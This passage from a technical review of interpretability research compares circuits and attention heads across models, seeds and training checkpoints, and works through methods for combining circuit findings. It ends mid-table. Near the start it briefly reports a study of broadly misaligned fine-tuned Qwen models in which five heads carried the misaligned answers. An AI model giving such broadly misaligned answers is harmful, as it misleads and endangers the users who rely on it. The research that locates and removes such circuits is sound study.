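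Findings from two models can't be combined until we know which parts of the models correspond. *LEMON* (2026) shows that a head's position is a poor guide to this. It compared two language models on an attention measure that is low at certain heads when a model is likely to hallucinate. Across all 32 × 32 positions, the correlation between the two models' values at the same position was 0.04.

Attention head numbering can carry over between models with a common ancestor. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three broadly misaligned fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model. Separate searches in the three versions found some of the same head positions. In each version, replacing the contributions of five selected heads with those from the original model reduced misaligned answers more than replacing other heads in the same layers. Checkpoints from a single training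 run also share their numbering, but a head's function can change between them.

### Circuits through training and across sizes

Much of the later work on this problem starts from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). The paper tracks circuits for four tasks across 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens.

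| Task | Example | What the model should prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "John gave a drink to", after a mention of John and Mary | "Mary" over "John" |
| Gendered pronouns | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" over "she" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 33 or higher over 32 or lower |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" over "is" |

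At each checkpoint, edges were scored with EAP-IG to search for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Specialised heads appeared at similar points in training across model sizes. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion training tokens, and name mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion.

Individual attention heads did not always keep the same function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Head 9 of layer 5 was the model's main successor head, which predicts the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 gained it. The model's performance stayed level throughout. Yin and Steinhardt later saw induction heads turn into function-vector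 heads in the same model family.

Tigges and colleagues describe such replacements but don't give an overall rate. The closest measure they report is the Jaccard overlap between the components of circuits at different checkpoints. Overlap was generally higher and steadier in the larger models, but the circuit for gendered pronouns could change substantially even late in training.

To see whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, they tested three steps of the IOI circuit at each checkpoint. They scored each step by dividing the effect of ablating the heads they expected to matter by the effect of ablating every head that could contribute. For example, if ablating all earlier heads' influence on the name movers lowered the logit difference by 2, and ablating only the S-inhibition heads' influence lowered it by 1.2, the score would be 60%. Scores were generally above 50%, and above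 70% for the final step, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The scores did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles.

This is good evidence that the same roles remained important even when different heads performed them. It is weaker evidence that the whole algorithm stayed the same, because a score of 50% means that heads outside the proposed step account for half the effect. Tigges and colleagues checked this for only one task and one model family. They also had only one training run per model size, so they could not separate the effect of size from that of the seed.

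Some details of the circuits varied between models. The circuit in Pythia-160M had no duplicate token heads, while those in other sizes did. Copy suppression heads, which lower the logits of names already in the text, lowered the logit of the right name in GPT-2 Small, but in Pythia they helped by lowering the logit of the wrong name. Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.6 for gendered pronouns, 0.72 for IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.9 for greater-than. Within a single training run, circuit size sometimes fluctuated considerably, with no clear pattern.

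### What longer training and other model families add

Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B over about 4 trillion tokens, 13 times as many as in Pythia's training runs. At each of ten checkpoints, they found a separate circuit for every prompt and measured the share of its components that appeared in at least 95% of the circuits for that task. This share was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. Most of the later decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. Pythia's runs end at 300 billion tokens, which may be before much of this decline.

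From 9 billion tokens to the end of the main training stage, removing the IOI circuit took away 50% to 70% more of the model's original accuracy than removing random components did. After the last stage, which added 51 billion tokens of curated data with a falling learning rate, the gap was 9% to 13%. Either the model now relied less on the circuit or removing random components had become more damaging. The second explanation is plausible because OLMo-2-1B has only 272 components, and Li and Subramani found that removing a handful of random ones already lowers accuracy substantially.

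Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models from different training pipelines, each with about a billion active parameters. Unlike the other two, OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. Xu selected groups of attention heads by where they attended, ablated each group and measured the percentage-point change in IOI accuracy.

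| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Xu concludes that the method transfers between models but the circuit does not. Across IOI and three other tasks, no two of the 12 task-model combinations had both the same most important kind of head and a similar effect from it.

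The Pythia results conflict less with Tigges and colleagues than they appear to. Previous token heads carry out an early step of the 2022 IOI circuit, so removing them could break the same algorithm. Ablating the name mover and S-inhibition heads together also reversed the model's preference, changing the logit difference from +4.00 to −0.47. Ablating the name movers alone may have done no harm because other heads compensated.

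The results for OLMo and OLMoE are harder to fit to one algorithm, because ablating previous token heads improved their accuracy. These models might detect the repeated name with duplicate token heads, which Xu did not test. A real difference between model families would not be surprising, since early attention contributes more to factual recall in Qwen than in Llama. Xu's experiment also calls for caution, because its set-up must differ somehow from that of Wang and colleagues. Xu reports that GPT-2 Small prefers the right name on only 57% of IOI prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%.

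### Five ways in which components can correspond

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five "axes of correspondence" for comparing components of different models. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers classify cells by gene expression, connections and other properties even though no two brains are identical.

| Axis | Two components correspond if they |
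|---|---|
| Function | Do the same job |
| Development | Emerge at a similar point in training |
| Position | Lie in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relation | Interact with other components in similar ways |
| Configuration | Occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights |

Trott tested development and position on previous token heads, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each model read ten English stories at 16 checkpoints. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score is the average attention that each token gives to the one before it:

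R = 1/(n − 1) × Σ A(i, i − 1), summed over i from 2 to n,

where A(i, j) is the share of attention that goes from token i to token j.

The heads emerged at nearly the same time in every seed, around step 1,000 (2 billion tokens). A single curve fitted to all seeds and sizes explained 95% of the variation in each model's highest score. The highest scores over time had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. These correlations are high partly because any two curves that rise once at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly.

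Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and faster. Their highest scores were also higher, which could be partly because these models have more heads to choose from.

The layers in which heads formed were less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest previous token heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used a similar design to study heads that help distinguish the senses of ambiguous words, across all 154 checkpoints of nine Pythia-14M seeds. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the layers of the most important heads in that study also varied with the seed.

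Trott accepts that function is probably the only strictly necessary axis for comparing circuits, but argues that the others still provide useful information. One objection is that where or when two circuits formed makes no difference if they do the same job. But a difference in timing may be traceable to something else that distinguishes the models. And if circuits with the same function also match in timing and connections, there is more reason to believe that they are the same.

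The second part of the reply matters most for combining findings, because tests of function are often weak. Trott's own study measured only where heads attend, which doesn't establish what they contribute to the output. But the other axes are not equally informative. Several kinds of specialised circuit begin to form between 2 and 10 billion tokens of training, so a shared time of emergence is weak evidence that two heads are of the same kind.

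### Matching heads between seeds

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, matched heads directly by their attention patterns. They trained 26 variants of a GPT-style model, with 2 to 12 layers, from many seeds: 50 for each of the smaller variants and 5 for each 12-layer one. The procedure for one head has three steps:

1. Run the same prompts through two models. For each prompt, calculate the cosine similarity between the head's attention pattern and that of every head in the same layer of the other model.
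2. Average over the prompts and keep the highest result, which identifies the best match.
3. Repeat with every other seed and average the best matches to get the head's stability.

For example, suppose a head's similarities to the four heads of a second model are 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. Its similarities to the four heads of a third model are 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3. The best matches are 0.9 and 0.7, so the head's stability is their mean, 0.8.

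In an eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models and with longer prompts. Allowing heads to be matched with heads in other layers raised stability only slightly. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, made heads noticeably more stable in the deeper models and hardly changed performance.

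High scores in the early and late layers may overstate how well individual heads correspond. Heads in those layers resembled one another more within the same model, so each had several possible matches elsewhere, and the procedure allows two heads to match the same one. Many heads also attend mainly to the first token regardless of the text, so any two of them will match well even if they have nothing else in common. Xu puts the share of such heads at 43% to 78% in models of about a billion parameters.

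Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream varied less between seeds than the heads that write to it. They used a different similarity measure for the stream, so its scores are not on the same scale as those for the heads. Still, one would expect this result if different seeds divide similar work among their heads differently.

Very small networks can differ even more. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) trained networks from 32 seeds on each of two tasks and compared a numerical fingerprint of each network's circuit. The average similarity between seeds was 0.18 to 0.20, close to chance. The circuits also kept changing after the networks had learned the task. Half of this reorganisation took a median of 350 more steps, and 90% of it took between 1,250 and 1,850. Networks with low similarity can still use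 the same algorithm. For example, two networks that add numbers on circles of different frequencies can follow the same steps with very different weights.

### Testing for the same algorithm without naming it

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a test for whether two models share an interpretation, meaning a description of their algorithm at a chosen level of detail. The test does not require matching individual components or writing the interpretation down. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

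Exact equivalence is too strict for real networks, so Sun and Toneva also define a distance between interpretations. It is the largest distance from any implementation of either interpretation to the nearest implementation of the other (the Hausdorff distance). For example, if the implementations of one interpretation lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and those of the other at 2, 3 and 5, the distance is 2, because the implementation at 5 is 2 away from its nearest counterpart, at 3. Two interpretations are approximately equivalent if this distance is below a chosen threshold.

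Nobody can list every implementation, so the algorithm, called Congruity, works with samples:

1. Create variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact.
2. Draw two variants of model 1 and one of model 2. Score 1 point if the hidden activity of the first variant is at least as close to that of the other variant of model 1 as to that of model 2's variant. Closeness depends on how well a linear map can turn one set of activity into the other.
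3. Do the same with the models' roles reversed, so that each round scores 0, 1 or 2 points.
4. After n rounds with a total score of s, calculate

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two models' variants are indistinguishable, each comparison is a coin toss, so the average score, s/n, is 1 and congruity is 1. If variants of the same model are always closer to each other, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. If they are closer in 187 of 200 comparisons, s/n is 1.87 and congruity is 0.13.

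Sun and Toneva tested the congruity measure on networks whose algorithms they knew. The networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for this task, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 networks for each, with different architectures and weights. All the networks were at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the measure reflected both small and large differences between algorithms.

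They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on IOI, using ten variants of each model and 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, including one by Tigges and colleagues that found the same circuit across Pythia sizes and a different one in GPT-2.

The IOI result is harder to interpret than the one from the artificial task. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training data and architecture, and either difference could make their activity less similar even if they used the same algorithm. Researchers also need to know which components lie outside the circuit before they can create variants, so missing part of the circuit could distort the result.

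Sun and Toneva prove that similar hidden activity limits how far apart two interpretations can be, provided that implementations of the same interpretation do not differ too much. A vague interpretation can be implemented in many very different ways, which makes the limit too loose to be useful. An extreme example is "the model outputs the right name", which is true of every network that solves IOI but doesn't explain how any of them solves it.

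### Whether a mechanism needs confirmation across training and seeds

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should confirm a mechanism throughout training and in different settings before relying on it. In their view, a trained model is a snapshot of a process, and a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes an incidental detail of one snapshot. A scientific claim should describe what stays the same when such details change.

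Biderman and colleagues' clearest warning involves selective neurons, which respond to one class of output, such as a particular kind of image. Later work found that these neurons, which had looked like a promising way to understand networks, damaged performance and were left over from early training. Biderman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers changed when a language model developed internal syntactic structure. The experiment confirmed that this structure led to a later jump in grammatical ability, which would have been difficult to establish from the finished model alone.

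Their main success story is induction heads. They write that research has confirmed the link between these heads and in-context learning across training and settings, but note that later results complicate it. Induction heads form reliably in many models, yet Yin and Steinhardt's ablations suggest that larger models depend on them very little for few-shot tasks. Finding a mechanism repeatedly therefore doesn't establish what it is for.

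Repeating an analysis across seeds also can't reveal errors caused by the method. Biderman and colleagues point out that two popular tools, sparse autoencoders and saliency maps, give plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights. A researcher who used such a tool on 50 seeds could find the same convincing pattern every time. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones would catch this problem.

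How much confirmation a finding needs also depends on the claim. An explanation of why one deployed model gave a harmful answer can be correct even if no other seed works the same way. Trott grants that research of this kind does not need to generalise but thinks most of the field wants to make general claims. Those are hard to test because most developers do not release extra seeds or intermediate checkpoints, and the models that come with them are small by current standards.

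Biderman and colleagues expect a related objection, that safety researchers may be unable to wait for a theory of training while companies are already deploying models. They agree that short-term fixes are often necessary and want the study of training to supplement those fixes. They also argue that many recurring failures, such as jailbreaks, result from patching finished models without learning why the behaviour developed.

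When models trained from several random seeds are available, repeating an analysis across them can show what share of networks an explanation covers, as well as whether it holds for more than one. Wu and colleagues' account of group multiplication guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks they trained, which studying any single network would not have revealed.

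## Greedy conflict resolution and weighting by reliability

After researchers decide which parts of two models correspond, they still have to combine what different studies found about those parts. The simplest procedures either choose between the findings or average them. An invented example shows how these procedures work and where they fail.

Suppose researchers have matched an attention head in model 1 to one in model 2. They ablate each head and measure what share of a behaviour the model loses. They use method A on model 1 only and method B on both models.

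| Report | Model | Method | Share of the behaviour lost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | A | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| B1 | 1 | B | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B2 | 2 | B | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The standard error is the typical size of the error from testing a limited number of prompts. A1 and B1 differ by 1.8 times the standard error of their difference, and B1 and B2 by 1.4 times, so neither gap is convincing on its own. A1 and B2 differ by 3.6 times the standard error, so that gap probably has a cause besides chance, which could be the model, the method or both.

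### Greedy conflict resolution

Greedy conflict resolution first turns each finding into a claim, weighted by how well supported it is. It then goes through the claims from highest weight to lowest, accepting each one that doesn't contradict those already accepted and discarding the rest.

Suppose a head counts as important if ablating it removes at least 0.25 of the behaviour. A1 and B1 then become "the head is important", and B2 becomes "the head is not important". A1 is the most precise report, so the procedure accepts it first. It then keeps B1, which agrees with A1, and drops B2. The final answer is that the head is important, with no record of the conflicting result.

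B2 may be correct about model 2. It contradicts A1 only because the claims don't specify which model they describe. If they did, the procedure would accept all three, but it would not determine whether the head does the same job in both models.

Turning measurements into yes-or-no claims also discards information. B1 is half a standard error above the threshold, and B2 is one and a half below it. If the errors are normally distributed and nothing else is known, B1 has a 69% chance of being on the right side of the threshold and B2 has a 93% chance. The procedure keeps the less certain claim because it agrees with A1. With a threshold of 0.35, B1 would also become "not important", and A1 would be the only report left.

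Even when the claims are well defined, the greedy procedure can miss the best consistent set. Suppose claim X has a weight of 0.9 and contradicts both Y (0.7) and Z (0.6), which are compatible with each other. The procedure accepts X and discards Y and Z, for a total weight of 0.9, but accepting Y and Z would give 1.3. A computer can find the best set by checking every combination. This is easy for 20 claims (about a million combinations), but longer lists soon require more efficient methods.

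Whether 1.3 is better than 0.9 depends on what the weights mean. Adding them makes sense if they measure amounts of evidence. If they are probabilities based on independent evidence, X is the better choice, because the chance that X is true and the others false is proportional to 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108, while the chance that Y and Z are true and X false is proportional to 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042.

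Methods for finding circuits often make greedy choices too, about edges instead of claims. ACDC, for example, prunes edges one at a time. Chen and colleagues found that changing the order in which ACDC visits the edges gave substantially different circuits for indirect object identification (IOI), even with the same threshold. Redundancy would produce this effect, because if either of two edges is enough, ACDC can safely remove whichever it visits first and must then keep the other.

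### Exact selection on a benchmark

Researchers have tested whether replacing greedy choices with exact ones gives better circuits. The test used a benchmark from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions in four language models. A fifth, specially trained model has a known circuit. The benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N as

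f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is a logit difference and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and receives two scores:

- CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better.
- CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better.

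If every circuit had a faithfulness of 1.5, CPR would be 1.5 and CMD would be 0.5. CPR therefore rewards circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the model does, while CMD penalises them. Entrants can select different circuits for the two scores.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, started from EAP-IG scores for every edge. The usual greedy procedure works backwards from the output, adding the highest-scoring edges that feed the components already chosen. They replaced it with integer linear programming, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total score for a given number of edges.

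The exact method found higher totals, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. On the validation data, it improved CMD in three of six combinations of model and task and CPR in two. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the edge scores don't match the edges' true importance closely enough for a better total to matter. Likewise, when claims conflict, finding the best consistent set helps only if the weights are good.

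### Averaging the measurements

Averaging avoids the yes-or-no threshold. The standard method in meta-analysis, the statistical combination of separate studies, weights each result by the inverse of its squared standard error:

average = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ².

A1 has a weight of 400, and B1 and B2 have weights of 100 each. The average is (400 × 0.50 + 100 × 0.30 + 100 × 0.10) / 600 = 0.40, and its standard error is 1/√600, or 0.04.

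This calculation assumes that all three reports measure the same true value and differ only by chance. It also gives more weight to precise estimates, even when they are biased. For example, running attribution patching on more prompts would reduce the standard error without removing the bias from its constant-slope assumption.

The heterogeneity statistic Q tests whether chance alone could explain the differences:

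Q = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − average)² = 4 + 1 + 9 = 14.

If sampling error alone explained the differences between the reports, Q would average 2, one less than the number of reports, and would reach 14 only about once in 1,100 cases. A related statistic, I², estimates the share of the variation that sampling error doesn't explain. Here it is (14 − 2)/14, or 86%.

A random-effects average allows for this. It assumes that each report has its own true value, drawn from a distribution whose spread the analyst estimates from the data. The common DerSimonian–Laird formula gives the variance of that distribution as

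τ² = (Q − 2) / (Σ wᵢ − Σ wᵢ² / Σ wᵢ) = 12/300 = 0.04,

so the true values have a standard deviation of 0.20. Each report's new weight is 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²).

| | Weight of A1 | Weight of B1 | Weight of B2 | Average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One true value | 67% | 17% | 17% | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Random effects | 37% | 31% | 31% | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The weights are now nearly equal, because the differences between reports are much larger than most of the standard errors. The standard error of the average has tripled, which better reflects how uncertain the average is. It may still be too small, because three reports are too few to estimate the spread of the true values well. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.56. The Hartung–Knapp correction, which allows for the small number of reports, gives a wider interval, from −0.19 to 0.81.

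The random-effects average also treats A1, B1 and B2 as a random sample from a larger population of results. This is a poor assumption because two of them share a model and two share a method. The average of 0.31 describes neither head, and it doesn't show whether the variation comes from the models or the methods. Separating the two requires fitting model and method effects together.

### Combining yes-or-no claims

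Some findings have no number to average. If several methods only classify heads as important or not, likelihood ratios can account for each method's reliability. A method's likelihood ratio for "important" is the fraction of important heads it labels important, divided by the fraction of unimportant heads it labels important.

Suppose method A labels 80% of important heads and 10% of unimportant ones as important, a ratio of 8. Method B does so for 60% and 20%, a ratio of 3. If one head in five is important, the odds before any test are 1 to 4. If both methods label a head important, the odds rise to 1/4 × 8 × 3 = 6, a probability of 86%. If only A does, B's ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the odds are 1/4 × 8 × 0.5 = 1, a probability of 50%.

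These calculations need each method's error rates, which researchers rarely know. The Dawid–Skene method, which two statisticians published in 1979 to study errors by clinicians, estimates the error rates and the right answers together:

1. Take the majority answer for each head as the provisional truth.
2. Estimate each method's error rates by comparing its answers with the provisional truth.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each head is important.
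4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until the results settle.

This works well if there are many heads and at least three methods that do better than chance and make their errors independently. A method that often disagrees with the others gradually loses influence.

Shared errors have the opposite effect. Suppose method A is right 70% of the time, a near-copy of A always gives the same answers, and an unrelated method C is right 90% of the time. A and its copy win every vote, so the procedure estimates that both are 100% accurate. C's estimated accuracy is only 66%, the rate at which it agrees with them (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). Repeating the steps doesn't change these estimates, so C has the least influence despite being the most accurate method.

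Likelihood ratios have the same weakness. If A has a ratio of 8 and an analyst counts its copy as a separate source, the combined ratio becomes 64. In the earlier example, this would raise the probability that a head is important from 67% to 94% without any new evidence. Adding a copy of A1 to the invented example also distorts the inverse-variance average, moving it from 0.40 to 0.44 and cutting its standard error from 0.04 to 0.03.

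Nearly identical methods are common in circuit research. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for EAP and EAP-IG, which differ only in where they take the gradient. EAP takes it only at the clean input, while EAP-IG averages it over a set of points that includes the clean input.

Seth and colleagues compared six methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small, checking each method's top attention heads against 15 heads from the published circuit. They also measured how much of the behaviour each circuit preserved when they patched or ablated everything else.

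| Method | Published heads found, out of 15 | Score with the rest patched | Score with the rest ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

EAP-GP is a third gradient method from the same family. In a simple vote, these three methods would account for half of the six votes, and their agreement would look like confirmation from three separate sources. CD-T doesn't use gradients. It tracks how much of each component's activity comes from the relevant part of the input. Its circuit preserved the behaviour well but consisted mostly of MLP layers. A vote would discard this result largely because no other method is closely related to CD-T, although preserving the behaviour well doesn't show that CD-T is right.

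One remedy is to combine the methods in a family and count the result as a single source. This can give the family too little weight, because related methods may still differ in useful ways. If two estimates each have a standard error of 0.10, their average has a standard error of 0.07 when their errors are independent and just under 0.10 when the errors have a correlation of 0.9. An analyst who can estimate the correlation can count the second method partially, rather than fully or not at all.

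### A plain mean of several methods

The 2025 shared task at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, tested whether combining methods works in practice. Entrants submitted circuits or edge scores, and the organisers evaluated them on private MIB test data. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined the scores that several methods gave each edge by taking the mean, a weighted average, the maximum or the minimum. The plain mean worked best, though they don't give figures for the other three.

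Their main experiments averaged EAP and the input and activation versions of EAP-IG. They also used edge pruning, which trains a model to select the edges to keep, and started its training from EAP-IG scores. The table gives CPR scores from Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, and averages calculated from those scores.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, IOI | Qwen2.5 0.5B, IOI | Qwen2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Average |
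|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG over inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 1.55 |
| EAP-IG over activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 | 1.41 |
| Mean of these three | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Edge pruning | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Mean of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |

On IOI, the mean of the three gradient methods beat each of them, even in Qwen, where EAP did very badly. The methods have similar formulas, but their errors must have partly cancelled out. On multiple-choice questions, the two weaker methods pulled the mean well below the best method's score. Mondorf and colleagues report a slightly higher average of 1.59 for EAP-IG over inputs, so the three-method mean may only have tied with it overall. Adding edge pruning made the larger difference.

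Better weights might have prevented the loss on multiple-choice questions, but estimating them would introduce errors on top of those in the scores. Equal weights avoid this problem. Taking the maximum or minimum is risky because a single method's mistake can determine an edge's score.

Mondorf and colleagues also had to put the scores on comparable scales before averaging them. The gradient methods all estimate the effect of patching an edge, but edge pruning gives each edge a value between 0 and 1 with no sign, so they had to work out separately whether each edge helped or hurt the behaviour. They also tried information flow routes but left that method out, in effect giving it a weight of zero, because its results were clearly weaker.

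The gains were mostly in CPR. On IOI, CMD hardly changed. On multiple-choice questions, the four-method mean had a CMD of 0.04, while EAP-IG over inputs had 0.05 in one paper and 0.08 in the other. Averaging therefore helped find components that promote the right answer, but there is less evidence that it gave a better picture of everything the model does. The results cover only three combinations of model and task.

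### Weights from models with known circuits

The most direct way to measure a method's reliability is to test it where the answer is known. Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to perform IOI using a circuit they had chosen in advance. They used this model to score methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edge outside it. AUROC is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for guessing.

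Arad and colleagues list these scores for five versions of the gradient methods, along with their results on GPT-2 Small.

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit | CPR on IOI in GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP with values from another input | 0.73 | 1.20 |
| EAP with optimised constants | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| EAP-IG over inputs | 0.71 | 1.85 |
| EAP-IG over activations | 0.81 | 1.82 |

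EAP-IG over inputs ranks last on the known circuit and first on GPT-2 Small, so weights based on one column would be nearly useless for predicting the other. The ranking may reverse because a model trained to follow a chosen circuit differs too much from an ordinary language model, or because CPR may reward something other than finding the right edges. Nobody knows the correct circuit in GPT-2 Small, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

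Reliability can also vary between tasks. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran EAP on ten artificial models with known circuits and measured how often the circuits it found gave the same answers as the full models. They agreed at least 95% of the time on eight tasks, but 59% and 26% of the time on the other two. EAP-IG's circuits agreed almost perfectly on all ten. A single weight for EAP would be too low for most of these tasks and far too high for two of them.

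### Weights from stability

When no right answer is available, researchers can check whether a finding survives small changes to the analysis. Méloux and colleagues showed how much circuits can change when researchers just resample the prompts, so giving more weight to the stable parts seems sensible. Li and Subramani selected stable parts by an unweighted vote, keeping components that appear in at least a set share of the circuits for individual prompts.

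Nikankin and colleagues used stability to filter edges. Across ten samples of the prompts, the scores of 9.1% of edges for IOI in GPT-2 Small changed sign. They kept only edges whose estimated confidence interval lay entirely beyond a threshold on one side of zero. On the validation data, this filter raised CPR in all six combinations of model and task but made CMD worse in four. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, CMD rose from 0.041 to 0.097.

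Their interval is also narrower than it should be. The spread of scores across resampled datasets already estimates the standard error, but they divide it by the square root of the number of resamples. With ten resamples, the interval is about a third of its proper width, and using more resamples would shrink it further without any new data. The filter therefore probably keeps many edges whose sign is still uncertain.

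*CIRCUS* applies the same idea to the analyst's thresholds. An edge's stability score is the share of settings in which it survives, and the strictest consensus circuit keeps only edges that survive in every setting. Here, too, the votes need to be independent to be useful. If each setting keeps everything that a stricter one keeps, this consensus is the same as the strictest setting's circuit. In tests on 50 prompts in Gemma 2 2B, the consensus circuit from three such settings matched a single setting's circuit on every prompt, while the consensus circuit from nine settings that were strict in different ways did so on only 8.

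The stable edges affected the model's output. On 20 prompts, patching the components of the consensus circuit shifted the output towards another prompt's answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random components and 1.6 for components matched on estimated influence. Among individual edges, however, stability had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of ablation, so it is a weak guide to an edge's importance. Weighting by the product of stability and estimated influence beat the unanimous vote on only 7 of 50 prompts in Gemma and 2 of 20 in Llama 3.2 1B.

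Stability under changes to the examples can come with a mathematical guarantee. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure that works with any method for finding circuits:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and find a circuit from what remains.
2. Repeat this many times (they used 1,000 runs) and record how often each component appears.
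3. Include a component if its estimated rate is reliably above a threshold τ, exclude it if its rate is reliably below 1 − τ, and otherwise make no decision.

The decisions are guaranteed against up to r added, removed or replaced examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

The formula holds because, with probability pʳ, the random deletions remove all r of the changed examples, and the run is the same as it would have been without the changes. The changes can therefore move a component's rate by at most 1 − pʳ. A component whose rate starts above τ stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the largest such r is 1. Deleting 99% of the examples in each run would raise r to 59 but leave much less data for finding each circuit.

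The paper's theorem, that the decision itself can't change, is slightly stronger than this argument supports. Suppose a component appears in every run, but a new example would remove it from any run that includes that example. With the example added, the component appears in 60% of runs. That is still a majority, but it is below the 95% threshold, so the procedure would now make no decision.

The procedure produced much smaller circuits. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, while ordinary EAP-IG needed 30%. For comparing years, the figures were 1% and 4%. On a harder version of IOI with prompts from outside the original set, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Anani and colleagues chose p and τ separately for each language task and reported the best settings, which may overstate the results somewhat.

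The guarantee covers only changes to the dataset, but the sample of prompts accounted for very little of the disagreement in Mahale's grid of analytic choices. Two teams using different metrics could each publish a certified circuit and still contradict each other. A biased method that makes the same mistake in every run would also pass certification.

### Weights from faithfulness

Faithfulness is an obvious source of weights, since researchers already report it for most circuits. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues tested whether it ranks circuits correctly by comparing pairs of circuits of the same size for the same task. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on one set of prompts. They then measured how often the circuit gave the model's answer on new prompts, or a correct answer when the task was comparing years. They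 counted a pair as misranked if the more faithful circuit did worse on the new prompts.

They ran four methods many times on four tasks, including IOI, in pretrained language models. The table shows the share of misranked pairs, with the average loss in agreement in brackets.

| Method | Replacement from other prompts | Replacement with averages | Replacement with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
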